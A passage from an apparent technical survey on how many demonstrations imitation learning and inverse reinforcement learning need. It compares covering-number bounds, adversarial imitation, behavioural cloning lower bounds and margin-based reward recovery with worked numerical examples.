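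Neu and Szepesvári also tested the effect on a 10 by 10 grid with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps. They mixed the features with a random invertible matrix, which changes their scales but still allows them to express the true reward. The average error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm, a close relative of the projection algorithm, rose from 0.047 to 0.070. The error of Neu and Szepesvári's own method, which follows gradients that do not depend on how the reward is parameterised, stayed near zero. This comparison is weak evidence because the 0.047 average has a standard deviation of 0.148, and because the error measures disagreement with the expert's actions, which only their method minimises directly.

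### From finite to infinite classes

For classes without a convenient formula for D, a covering argument reduces the infinite class to a finite one. Choose N(η) rewards that cover the class to within a distance η. On the scale used here, replacing a reward with its nearest neighbour changes the expert's true return by at most η, and the estimated return by at most η as well. So D is at most 2η plus the largest error among the N(η) chosen rewards. With η = ε/8, half of the permitted deviation covers the replacement and half covers the sampling error, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

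m ≥ (8/ε²) · log(2N(ε/8)/δ)

for rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards between −1 and 1 take four times as many.

For arbitrary reward tables, the logarithm of the covering number is of order SA · log(1/η), as shown earlier. On the grid at ε = 0.1, this logarithm is about 242,000, and the covering bound is 193 million demonstrations. The direct calculation gives 6.7 million, even if the expert visits every state-action pair. Both bounds grow linearly with table size, but the covering bound has a worse constant and an extra logarithmic factor.

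The covering argument does worse on the class where both Euclidean lengths are at most 1. The cover has up to (1 + 2/η)^k members, so the bound grows linearly with k and reaches about a million demonstrations at k = 64. The direct calculation gives 4,800 demonstrations for every k. A factor of k in a covering bound can therefore come entirely from the method of proof.

Covering numbers can also grow because the proof has to cover more than the rewards. In *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024), the learner does not know the dynamics and adds a bonus to its value estimates to encourage exploration. The bonus depends on a d by d matrix, so the logarithm of the covering number includes a term of order d² as well as the term of order d for the linear part.

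### Kernels and neural networks

Chen and colleagues prove a covering bound for general reward classes in which longer demonstrations count as more data. They measure return as average reward per step and assume that the expert's behaviour has settled into its long-run distribution and that its dependence on past states fades exponentially fast. If each demonstration has T steps and this dependence takes about ζ steps to fade, then m demonstrations are equivalent to about mT/ζ independent samples. With T = 1,000 and ζ = 50, one demonstration counts as 20 samples. The proof cuts each trajectory into blocks and analyses the odd and even blocks separately, since blocks with a gap between them are nearly independent.

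With rewards of absolute value at most B, the learner's worst-case gap exceeds the smallest achievable gap by at most order

B · √((log N(η) + log(1/δ)) / (mT/ζ)), with η = √(ζ/(mT)),

plus the algorithm's own optimisation error. The reward class enters through its covering number and its range.

One of their examples is a kernel class, in which rewards are weighted sums of q non-linear features, such as random waves of different frequencies. The logarithm of the covering number is of order q, so the number of samples grows linearly with q, up to logarithmic factors. This dependence on q may again come from the covering argument. Their smoothness condition limits the length of the feature vector regardless of q, and they also limit the length of the weight vector. With independent demonstrations, the Euclidean calculation above then gives a bound that does not contain q, so a kernel with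 infinitely many features need not require infinitely many demonstrations.

The analysis also covers rewards computed by ReLU networks, which alternate matrix multiplications with a step that sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the D₀ weight matrices has norm at most 1, so it does not lengthen any vector. A small change to one matrix therefore changes the output by at most a proportional amount, and covers of the individual matrices combine into a cover of the whole class. The logarithm of the cover's size is at most about P · log(1 + 3D₀/η), where P is the number of weights. For a three-layer network with a million weights and η = 0.0125, this is about 6.5 million, and the resulting bound is in the billions of demonstrations.

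A bound this large is useless for planning. It covers every function the network could compute, including many that differ only in situations the expert never meets. Limiting the size of the weights can give much better bounds, as it does for linear classes, but the designer must know that a reward within those limits is good enough.

### Learning the reward and the dynamics together

Adversarial imitation learning makes the worst-case comparison a game between two players. The reward player looks for the reward in the class that best separates the expert from the learner, giving high values to what the expert does more often. The policy player then improves the learner's return under that reward. They alternate until no reward in the class separates the expert from the learner by much. Syed and Schapire's algorithm is a linear version with known dynamics, while practical methods such as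 GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) use neural networks for both players and collect environment samples during training.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse a version that learns an explicit model of the dynamics. They assume that the true reward, the true dynamics and the optimal policy all belong to the learner's classes. They also assume that rewards and dynamics are the same at every step of an episode and that the total reward along any trajectory lies between 0 and 1, but they allow the expert to randomise.

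Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add the transitions to the data.
2. Update the reward, using the difference between the learner's total reward in that episode and the expert's average in the demonstrations. The update rule guarantees that, over many rounds, the chosen rewards do nearly as well at separating the two as the best fixed reward.
3. Keep every model of the dynamics that explains the collected transitions nearly as well as the best one.
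4. Choose the policy and the remaining model that together promise the highest return under the current reward.

Step 4 is optimistic, so it sends the learner to places where the models still disagree. The final policy picks one of the policies from all rounds at random and follows it for an episode.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's return is within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class, if the number of demonstrations is of order

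m ≈ v_E · L_R/ε² + L_R/ε, with L_R = log(N_R/δ),

up to further logarithms. N_R is the covering number of the reward class, and v_E is the variance of the expert's return from one episode to the next, under whichever reward in the class makes it largest. Li and colleagues call the guarantee "second-order" because it depends on this variance. For linear rewards with d features, L_R is of order d. An earlier method, OPT-AIL, has a bound of order log N_R/ε² without the factor v_E.

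Lower variance reduces the number of demonstrations needed because an average of m returns with variance v is typically off by √(v/m). Bernstein's inequality turns this into a bound with a small correction of order 1/m. For L_R = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the formula gives 260,000 demonstrations at the largest possible variance (1/4), 20,000 at a variance of 0.01, and 10,000 at zero variance.

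A larger reward class can raise this number by increasing N_R and by increasing v_E, which is a maximum over the class. An expert's return may hardly vary under the true reward but vary a great deal under another candidate. For v_E to be zero, the return must be constant under every reward in the class. A deterministic expert in a deterministic environment meets this condition, but one in a noisy environment usually does not. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* penalises large rewards and departures from a reference policy, and obtains order 1/ε even for experts who randomise. This rate is for a regularised objective, not for the plain difference in return.

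The number of environment episodes n is of order

(1 + σ²(d_E · L_P + L_R))/ε² + (d_E · L_P + L_R)/ε.

Here σ² is the largest variance of the return over all policies the planner could choose and all rewards in the class. L_P is the analogue of L_R for the class of dynamics, and d_E, the eluder dimension, measures how many times a learner that has fitted its past data can still be wrong about a new situation. The size of the reward class also affects n, but it adds to the data needed to learn the dynamics rather than multiplying it. Even at zero variance, n still includes a 1/ε² term, which comes from the rule for updating the reward.

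Neither formula contains H explicitly, because the total reward over an episode is at most 1. If each step can earn up to 1, the total can reach H, so ε/H must replace ε. This multiplies the 1/ε² terms by H² if the variances stay on the scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. On a specially built family of problems, any algorithm that succeeds with probability at least one half needs order

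max(σ²/ε², σ² · log²|R|)

demonstrations, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. This matches the leading term of the upper bound in ε and in the variance, but not in the size of the class. In fact, the second term never dominates where the theorem applies. The family has at most 2^d rewards and the theorem requires ε below 1/(4d), so 1/ε² is always larger than log²|R|. Li and colleagues note that a minimax lower bound with an explicit factor of log|R| remains open, even for tabular problems. Their theorem therefore does not rule out a method whose need for demonstrations barely depends on the size of the reward class.

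The lower bound on environment episodes has a leading term of order σ² · log²|P| · e^(−m)/ε², where |P| is the number of candidate models. Li and colleagues conclude from it that their algorithm is nearly optimal in n when demonstrations are scarce. The factor e^(−m) severely limits this conclusion. At m = 20, it already makes the term about 500 million times smaller, while the other half of the theorem requires on the order of 2,500 demonstrations at σ² = 0.25 and ε = 0.01.

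Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their algorithm on simulated robots, using 64 demonstrations per task. On Humanoid, the hardest of three walking tasks, it averaged 5,816 over three runs, against 5,885 for the expert. With the same number of demonstrations, GAIL scored 1,614 and OPT-AIL 2,014. Since 64 demonstrations were evidently enough for the new algorithm, GAIL and OPT-AIL probably scored lower because of how they explored or optimised. On the other two tasks, OPT-AIL did about as well as the new algorithm.

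## Could another method match the expert with fewer demonstrations?

The bounds so far apply to particular methods, most of which estimate the expert's return by averaging over the demonstrations. A better estimator, or a method that never chooses a reward class, might need fewer demonstrations. Lower bounds limit the possible reduction, because in tabular problems with arbitrary rewards, the number of demonstrations any method needs grows in proportion to the number of states.

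### Tables with unknown dynamics

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. It uses no reward class and no environment samples. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyse it for S states, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their expert is deterministic but may act differently in the same state at different steps. For each state and step, the learner copies the expert's action if a demonstration shows it, and otherwise acts arbitrarily.

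Such a learner can fall behind the expert only after reaching a state that no demonstration visited at that step. If the expert is in a given state at a given step with probability p, the probability that it visits that state in a new episode and that all m demonstrations missed it is p(1 − p)^m. This is at most 1/(em) for every p, where e ≈ 2.718. Summing over S states and H steps bounds the probability of reaching an unvisited state by SH/(em), and the learner loses at most H when this happens. The expected loss is therefore at most SH²/(em), so on the order of SH²/ε demonstrations are enough to keep it at most ε.

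Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses a problem in which the expert's action earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state drawn from the starting distribution. Any other action sends the agent to a state where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. One state has nearly all the probability in the starting distribution, and each of the others has probability 1/(m + 1). At any given step, the chance that none of the m demonstrations visits a particular one of these rarer states is therefore about 37%.

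Suppose there are ten rare states, two actions, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations. At each step, the learner has about a 0.00037 chance of meeting a rare state where it has not seen the expert's action, which adds up to 3.7% over an episode. It guesses wrong half the time in these states, and each wrong guess loses about 50 steps of reward on average, so the expected loss is about 0.9 out of 100. Doubling the number of rare states, or halving the number of demonstrations, doubles the loss.

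Asking the expert questions during training does not help. A learner that departs from the expert's action enters the dead state and learns nothing more in that episode, so it learns no more than it would by watching the expert. The instance relies on the expert's action in a given state changing from step to step. If the expert always took the same action in the same state, 10,000 demonstrations of 100 steps would show each rare state about 100 times.

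Rajaraman and colleagues prove nearly the same upper bound, with an extra factor of log m, when the expert randomises and the learner copies the observed frequencies of actions. Their bound is on the loss averaged over all possible sets of demonstrations, so lucky datasets offset unlucky ones. With a single state and a single step, for example, the average loss is exactly zero after one demonstration, although the learner may do much better or much worse than the expert on any particular dataset.

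### Tables with known dynamics

A learner that knows the dynamics can plan its way back after a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert in every state and step that appears in the first half. For the remaining states, it chooses actions so that its policy visits states after an unseen one as often as the expert does in the second half.

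This takes less data than matching all visits, because few episodes pass through an unseen state. The probability that the expert has reached one by step t is of order St/m. Estimating how a total probability q is spread over S states from m samples produces an error of order √(Sq/m). With q = St/m, this is S√t/m, and summing over the steps gives a loss of order SH^{3/2}/m. The method therefore needs on the order of SH^{3/2}/ε demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most of order H√(S/m), so on the order of SH²/ε² demonstrations also suffice, which is fewer when ε is above √H.

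Here are the orders for a deterministic expert on the 128 by 128 grid with H = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dynamics | Result | Order of m | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Cloning, with matching lower bound | SH²/ε | 16 million | 164 million |
| Known | Matching all visits | SH²/ε² | 1.6 million | 164 million |
| Known | MIMIC-MD | SH^{3/2}/ε | 1.6 million | 16 million |
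| Known | Lower bound | SH/ε | 160,000 | 1.6 million |

The last row is based on an instance with states that the agent can never leave. If no demonstration includes the starting state, knowing the dynamics doesn't help, because the learner has never seen which action earns the reward there.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, show that the factor H^{3/2} is unavoidable by proving a lower bound of order H^{3/2}/ε on a problem with only three states. This bound contains no factor of S. Together with the older bound, it shows that the number of demonstrations must grow with S and with H^{3/2}, but it does not show that the number must grow with their product.

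The argument is easiest to follow in a version with four states. At each step the agent has a chance of about 1/m of reaching a fork, where one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other leads to a state that gives none. The expert's choice at the fork varies from step to step without pattern, and the demonstrations miss a constant fraction of these choices. Each missed choice changes the probability of ending up in the rewarding state by about 1/m. Since the errors are independent, H of them combine to √H/m. This error affects the reward at every later step, so the total error is H^{3/2}/m.

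An expert who sometimes takes the worthless branch is not maximising this reward. If the learner can assume that the expert is optimal, as is usual in inverse reinforcement learning, the loss on the four-state problem falls to order H log(mH)/m. For three-state problems that give reward only at the last step, it falls to order 1/m, up to logarithms, with no dependence on H. When the dynamics are unknown, the same assumption does not reduce the worst-case loss.

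An algorithm can use samples from the environment in place of known dynamics. Li and colleagues list a 2023 algorithm, MB-TAIL, that needs on the order of SH^{3/2}/ε demonstrations from a deterministic expert, fewer than cloning by a factor of √H. In exchange, it must run on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes of its own.

### Worst cases and robots

In experiments, adversarial imitation has nearly matched an expert on 1,000-step walking tasks after a single demonstration, which seems to contradict these rates. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, attribute this to the structure of the tasks, in which a robot that makes a wrong move falls over and earns no further reward. To reach the states the expert visits late in the task, the learner has to stay upright early on, so it can use the later part of a demonstration to learn what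 to do in earlier states that the demonstration doesn't include.

For a tabular model of such tasks, Xu and colleagues prove that a method that matches visit frequencies has a loss of at most order min(1, √(S/m)). Over 1,000 steps, a loss of about 1 is a tenth of a percent of the largest possible return. On problems where the agent can never leave its starting state, the same method's loss is on the order of H√(S/m). In this worst case, it needs on the order of SH²/ε² demonstrations to reach a loss of ε. That figure applies only to this algorithm and is not a minimax lower bound. MIMIC-MD needs fewer demonstrations when ε is small.

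### Is there a lower bound in the number of features?

When the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, nobody seems to have proved that matching an expert takes more demonstrations as the number of features k grows. Li and colleagues' survey of lower bounds includes no such result.

The tabular lower bounds do not supply one. In the problem with inescapable states, the reward is 1 for the expert's action in each state, so the weights on the indicator features add up to at least about S. Scaling the reward down until the weights add up to 1 divides the loss by at least the same factor. This leaves a bound of order at most H/ε, which does not depend on S.

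Even the log k factor in Syed and Schapire's bound may be unnecessary. It comes from requiring all k estimates to be accurate at once, but the true reward is one fixed weighted sum of the features. If some policy matches the estimated feature expectations exactly, as in the example with two rooms, that policy's loss is the sampling error of a single average. By Hoeffding's inequality, log(1/δ)/(2(ε(1 − γ))²) demonstrations are then enough, whatever k is. For the accuracy used earlier, that is 150 demonstrations. More data could be needed as k grows only when no policy matches the estimates.

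For discounted linear MDPs, Li and colleagues report matching upper and lower bounds by Moulin and co-authors (2025), of order W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) demonstrations. W limits the size of the reward weights, and the number of features does not appear. This agrees with the earlier calculation for weight vectors of limited Euclidean length, so in this setting the scale of the weights does determine how many demonstrations are needed.

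### Paying for a policy class

Outside tabular problems, cloning also needs a restricted class, in this case a class Π of policies that contains the expert's. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning that chooses the policy in Π under which the demonstrated actions are most likely. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, cloning a deterministic expert takes on the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations. Cloning an expert who randomises takes on the order of σ² log|Π|/ε², up to lower-order terms, where σ² is the variance of the expert's return. The lower bounds depend on ε and σ² in the same way but have no factor of log|Π|.

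On the grid, there are 4^16,384 deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and the logarithm of that number is about 22,700. Keeping the loss to a tenth of the largest return therefore takes on the order of 227,000 demonstrations. A reward class built from the 64 block features is much smaller, with a log covering number L_R of about 400 at fine resolution. For the same loss, Li and colleagues' formula, v_E · L_R/ε² + L_R/ε, gives about 14,000 demonstrations even at the largest possible variance, v_E = 1/4.

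Cloning needs fewer demonstrations than the reward-based method when the required accuracy is high enough, because its count grows only as 1/ε. With these numbers, the two methods need equally many at a loss of about 0.5% of the largest return. At 0.1%, cloning needs 23 million demonstrations and the reward-based method needs 100 million. If the environment is also deterministic, v_E is zero and both counts grow as 1/ε, so the method with the smaller class needs fewer demonstrations at every accuracy.

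### When is a small reward class enough?

A good policy depends on both the reward and the dynamics. Li and colleagues' method uses demonstrations to identify the reward and environment samples to identify the dynamics. A small reward class therefore saves the most demonstrations when the goal is simple, the dynamics are complicated and environment samples are easy to collect.

If the dynamics are known and every candidate reward has a unique optimal policy, the advantage over cloning disappears. A list of N rewards then produces at most N policies, and a learner can clone an optimal expert from that list with order (log N)/ε demonstrations. The reward class helps only by limiting the policies the learner has to consider.

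This changes when actions are tied. Suppose that in each state two of the four actions are equally good and the expert always picks the same one in that state. A single reward describes the task, but the expert could be following any of 2^S policies. A cloning learner uses demonstrations to find out which of the two actions the expert prefers, while a planner that knows the reward and the dynamics needs no demonstrations.

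For one-step problems with an optimal expert, Joshi and co-authors (2026) show that one can convert any policy class into a reward class that is no larger, but that a small reward class does not in general produce a small policy class. In the construction, each policy defines a reward of 1 for the actions it might take and 0 for the rest. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, describe this result and extend the construction to several steps, with value functions in place of rewards.

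Viano and colleagues also show that a small reward class may not help when the dynamics are unknown. They construct two-step problems in which the learner knows the reward exactly, so the reward class has one member and the logarithm of its size is zero. The learner still needs on the order of S/ε rounds of interaction, even if it can ask for the expert's action in every state it reaches. Knowing the reward tells the learner which states are good, but not which actions lead to them. The learner has to find those actions one state at a time, by asking the expert or trying them itself.

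This is consistent with Li and colleagues' upper bound, which allows for a large number of environment episodes. But when the dynamics are unknown, the logarithm of the reward class's size can never account for all the data that imitation needs.

### Paying for a value-function class

The expert's value function combines the reward and the dynamics by giving the expected future reward of each action in each state if the expert takes over afterwards. A learner that knows this function can act at least as well as the expert, and the function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. In one of Viano and colleagues' constructions, the expert's actions depend on irrelevant noise in its observations. Any policy class that covers all the possible experts is then exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions covers them all.

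Their algorithm, OVI, builds a policy one step at a time. For step h, it runs the policy it has already learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. It then repeatedly picks the value function under which the expert's answers look best compared with its own actions, and shifts probability toward actions which that function rates highly. If the class 𝒬 contains the expert's value function, the number of expert queries is of order

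H⁵ · G⁴ · log A · log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴,

up to further logarithms, where G is the largest possible return. For convex classes, the dependence on ε improves to 1/ε².

The factor 1/ε⁴ makes the number of queries large. With ten steps, four actions, G = 1, log(|𝒬|/δ) = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 14 billion queries, ignoring constants. Viano and colleagues also describe a variant that reuses the expert's answers and needs on the order of H³G² log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε² queries, or about a million here, even if the class is not convex. However, the number of episodes it runs itself still grows as 1/ε⁴. In another variant, both numbers grow as 1/ε², but it has to list a grid of value functions, which is impractical for neural networks. The fourth power therefore reflects the difficulty of computing efficiently and is not a known limit on what can be learned from the expert's answers.

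An expert query also differs from a demonstration because the learner chooses the state by going there. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace such queries. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with a class of only two value functions where any learner restricted to recorded demonstrations needs on the order of S/ε of them. A value function can be right about the states in the demonstrations without determining what to do in states the expert avoids.

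In experiments on four small control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. Each method received ten expert trajectories or ten rounds of queries. Cloning performed well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the network shrank, while OVI performed well even with 2. This fits the theory, although the version tested was simplified to use the same policy at every step, and network size is only a rough proxy for whether a class contains the right function.

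### Faster rates from regularisation

Another way to reduce the dependence on ε is to change the objective. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* adds two penalties to adversarial imitation. One subtracts (α/2)r² for each reward value r, averaged over a mixture of the expert's and the learner's visits and summed over the steps. The other charges a policy τ times its KL divergence from a known reference policy, a measure of how far its action probabilities differ. With α and the mixture fixed, the number of demonstrations is of order

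H · log N_R/ε,

up to logarithms, even if the expert randomises. The covering number N_R is taken at a resolution of 1/m², so a class with k parameters contributes about k log m.

The quadratic penalty removes one power of ε. Suppose the expert takes some action more often than the learner by an amount g, and the reward player chooses r to maximise g·r − αr²/2. The best choice is r = g/α. If sampling error shifts the estimate of g by u, the chosen r is wrong by u/α, but the objective falls only u²/(2α) below its maximum. Since u is typically about 1/√m, this shortfall is of order 1/m. Without the penalty, the objective is linear in r, so an estimate with the wrong sign puts r at the wrong end of its range, and the shortfall can be proportional to u.

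The theorem assumes that the reward class is convex, with values between −1 and 1. It also assumes that the learner's class of value functions can represent every one-step planning update the algorithm could make. This second assumption is much stronger than requiring the class to contain one correct value function, and a larger reward class makes it harder to satisfy.

The ε in this result bounds the error in the penalised game, not the ordinary difference in return, but the two are easy to relate. Since the expert's own policy is one that the learner could have played, the guarantee implies an ordinary loss of at most

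ε + αH/2 + τK,

where K is the expert's total KL divergence from the reference policy. With α = 1 and H = 100, the middle term alone is 50, on a scale where returns run from −100 to 100. To bring it down to ε, one has to set α = 2ε/H. The full bound on demonstrations contains a factor of 1/α, so the count returns to order H² log N_R/ε², the same as for unpenalised methods. Regularisation therefore saves demonstrations for a designer who wants the penalised objective for its own sake, but this theorem does not make it cheaper to match the expert's return.

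### Choosing which demonstrations to request

All of these counts except those for expert queries assume that demonstrations start wherever the task starts. A learner that can choose the starting state can request demonstrations from states where its candidate rewards disagree. Suppose it has a prior over a finite list of rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule. On average, the total information it gains about the reward cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. If every request before it stops is expected to yield at least g units of information, the expected number of requests is at most the entropy divided by g. For 1,000 equally likely rewards, the entropy is log 1,000, about 6.9, so g = 0.05 gives at most 138 requests. If the prior instead puts 90% on one reward and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 1.0 and the limit is about 20, although the class is the same size. With a uniform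 prior over a cover of a k-parameter class, the entropy is the logarithm of the covering number, so the limit depends on k again. The bound holds on average over rewards drawn from the prior, so it gives little assurance if the prior is wrong. It also depends on g, which can be very small when the expert is noisy or when no available starting state separates the remaining candidates.

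## How much data does it take to recover one reward that explains the expert?

If the expert always takes the best action, the data needed to find one reward that explains its behaviour depends mainly on how much better that action is than the alternatives. The published upper and lower bounds also grow with the number of states, but they are very far apart. If the expert takes better actions more often, but not always the best one, its behaviour is enough to estimate the reward itself, and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

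### Why explaining is stricter than matching

Suppose an agent moves between a workshop and a hallway. From either room, the expert's action leads to the workshop with probability 0.51, and the only other action leads there with probability 0.50. A reward for being in the workshop explains this expert. A learner that has to estimate the probabilities might estimate that the expert's action is the less likely of the two to lead to the workshop. The expert would then seem to be avoiding the workshop, and the learner would return a reward for being in the hallway. Under that reward and the true dynamics, the expert's action is the worse choice in both rooms.

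A reward that explains the expert must make the expert's action optimal in every state, including states that contribute almost nothing to the expert's return. If the true reward is 1 in the workshop and 0 in the hallway, a learner that only has to match the expert's return loses just 0.01 per step by taking the wrong action, even though the reward it inferred is completely wrong. To keep the chance of a reversed estimate in a given room below 5%, the learner needs about 13,500 samples of each action there.

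Any reward that is the same in every state, such as the all-zero reward, explains any expert, so a meaningful guarantee has to exclude such rewards.

### The geometry of explaining rewards

Komanduru and Honorio consider rewards that depend only on the state, so the reward class has dimension S. They label the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action 1. The expert's expected discounted reward from each state is then (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Action 1 is optimal if, in every state i, it leads to next states that are at least as valuable on average as those reached by any other action a:

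(P₁(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Everything to the left of R is a vector of S numbers, F_ai, which depends only on the dynamics. There are S(A − 1) of these vectors, and a reward explains the expert when its product with each of them is at least zero. In the workshop example they all equal (0.01, −0.01), so a reward explains the expert if it is at least as high in the workshop as in the hallway.

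Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three cases. If the vectors surround the origin, they state that no non-zero reward explains the expert, although a constant reward always does, because its product with every vector is zero. If the origin lies on the boundary of the region the vectors span, an explaining reward exists but always leaves the expert's action tied with some alternative. Even an arbitrarily small estimation error can make that alternative look better, so no finite number of samples is enough. If the origin lies outside the region, some reward makes the expert's action strictly better in every state, and a learner can find one from finite data.

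### The margin and the algorithm

Their condition for this last case is β-strict separability. It requires a reward R* whose absolute values sum to 1 and that satisfies F_ai · R* ≥ β for every state and every alternative action. In the workshop example, the largest possible β is 0.01.

The learner doesn't know R* or β. It estimates the vectors from samples of the dynamics and solves a linear program:

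minimise the sum of |R(s)| over all states, subject to F̂_ai · R ≥ 1 for all a and i.

This is a form of support vector machine, a classification method that separates points by a margin. The constraints exclude constant rewards because their products are zero. Minimising the absolute values favours rewards that are zero in most states, and the proof also relies on this minimisation.

Suppose each entry of each estimated vector is within ε of its true value. Then the reward R*/(β − ε) satisfies the constraints, so the absolute values of the entries of the learner's solution R̂ add up to at most 1/(β − ε). Replacing the estimated vectors with the true ones changes each product by at most ε times that sum, so each true product is at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is non-negative when ε ≤ β/2.

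In practice the designer rarely knows β, but can use the same argument to check the reward R̂ after recovering it. If ε bounds the estimation error, and ε times the sum of the absolute values in R̂ is at most 1, then R̂ explains the expert under the true dynamics.

### From S² to the number of possible next states

The published theorem guarantees an explaining reward with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of environment samples satisfies

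n ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · (((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4SA/δ).

Here d is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of the transition matrices, and α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in a single step from the start. Komanduru and Honorio's preprint had S in place of d, which gives order S² log(SA)/β² if one ignores α and γ.

Both versions bound the error in each transition probability and then add up the errors along a row. The preprint allows for an error in all S entries. But an estimate based on observed transitions assigns zero probability to impossible next states, so only the d entries for possible next states can be wrong. On the 128 by 128 grid, an agent has at most four possible next states, and counting only those entries reduces the bound by a factor of about 17 million at γ = 0.99.

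The reachability condition offsets part of this gain. The probabilities of reaching the S states add up to at most 1, so α is at most 1/S, which adds a factor of at least S. Taken literally, the condition also contradicts sparsity, because the start state's row then has S non-zero entries and d equals S. The theorem gives a real improvement if each trajectory instead starts in a random state, as in the experiments.

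A sample here is the next state observed after a chosen action, since the learner already knows the expert's policy. The count is per action, so the total is A times larger.

Even the factor d² is an artefact of adding up errors along a row. Entry j of F_ai measures how much better action 1 is than action a when the only reward is 1 in state j. The learner therefore needs to estimate only S fixed value functions, one for each state j. Suppose a generative model supplies n₀ draws for every state and action. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over S²A combinations limit the error in the average next-state value to √(log(2S²A/δ)/(2n₀))/(1 − γ). Errors in later steps increase this by a factor of at most 2/(1 − γ). Requiring the result to be at most β/2 gives

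n₀ ≥ 8 log(2S²A/δ) / (β²(1 − γ)⁴).

The total, n₀SA, still grows with the number of states because the learner has to sample each of them. But the dimension of the reward class now appears only inside the logarithm. For weighted sums of k features between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives log(2kSA/δ), with β as the best margin for weights whose absolute values add up to 1. On the grid, increasing the number of features from 64 to 16,384, with the same margin and δ = 0.05, raises the number of samples by 29%.

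### A lower bound from problems that look alike

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a family of two-action problems that are hard to tell apart. In all of them, the expert's action leads to each of the S states with probability 1/S. The other action's probabilities deviate slightly from 1/S, in directions that vary from problem to problem.

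These directions come from a spherical code, a set of points on a sphere with a minimum angle between any two. Joining neighbouring points produces a solid with flat faces, and the rays from its centre through a face form a cone. Each face defines one problem, and after a change of coordinates, the face's centre gives a reward that explains the expert in that problem and in no other. To return such a reward, a learner must identify which problem it has been given.

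By Fano's inequality, if N problems are equally likely and the data carry I units of information about which one is real, any learner picks the wrong one with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log N. When all the transition probabilities are close to 1/S, each observed transition carries very little information.

Komanduru and Honorio work out sample counts for the simplest code, which has S equally spaced points and therefore S faces. With deviations of length 1/√(2S(S − 1)), any learner fails at least half the time if it observes no more than

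(S − 1)(½ log S − log 2)(1 − √(S/(2(S − 1)))) + 1

transitions. This is of order S log S, and for 100 states it is about 47. Smaller deviations reduce the margin and make the problems harder to distinguish, which gives a bound of order log S/(S²β²).

In this family β² = 1/(2S(S − 1)(S − 2)), so the margin β shrinks as S grows and is about 0.0007 at 100 states. S log S therefore does not describe growth at a fixed margin. The second formula applies only to margins at or below this value of β. Larger codes would provide many more problems and perhaps a stronger bound, but the proof for them assumes that an irregular face is at least as tall as a regular one with the same shortest edge. A flat triangle is a counterexample to that assumption.

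### The gap and the experiments

At S = 100, γ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the margin of about 0.0007, the lower bound is 47 transitions. The 2019 theorem requires about 2 × 10¹³ transitions per action, even with the most favourable α, 1/100. The calculation with fixed value functions reduces this to about 64 billion in total. The lower bound scales with S as S log S, the theorem's requirement as S⁶ log S, and the calculation's as S⁴ log S.

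We can therefore learn little from these bounds about how much more data a larger reward class needs. S is both the number of reward parameters and the number of states whose transitions the learner has to estimate, and neither theorem separates these two effects. Recovering every reward that explains the expert is harder, and Metelli and colleagues have upper and lower bounds for that task that nearly match.

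In their 2019 experiments, Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each, at γ = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.0032. Their program found an explaining reward in almost all of them once the number of samples was of order S² log(SA)/β², which is about 19 million for seven states. Four other methods, including Ng and Russell's linear program, did much worse, partly because methods designed to match returns or fit a prior are not designed to pass this test. The discount factor also makes the problems unusually easy, because 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is about 1.5 at γ = 0.1 and 100 million at γ = 0.99.

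The 2021 check used the same seven-state setting, where the lower bound is about 370 transitions. All five methods succeeded less than half the time with about that many transitions and improved only with many more. A second test used β ≈ 0.0056. The paper's text gives five states and the figure caption gives seven, but the bound is about 115 transitions either way. These results are consistent with the lower bound but barely test it, because the bound applies to a specially built family of problems and the experiments used random ones.

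### Experts who take better actions more often

A softmax expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's long-run value (including a bonus for unpredictability) and τ is a temperature. At a high temperature, the expert chooses almost at random. In the one-step choice of meals, suppose τ = 1 and the expert picks the muffin 60% of the time, the cake 30% and the soup 10%. The difference in reward between two meals is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the designer fixes the soup's reward at 0, the cake's reward is log 3, about 1.10, and the muffin's is log 6, about 1.79.

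With many states, the policy leaves one free number per state, as described earlier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes this freedom with one equation per state:

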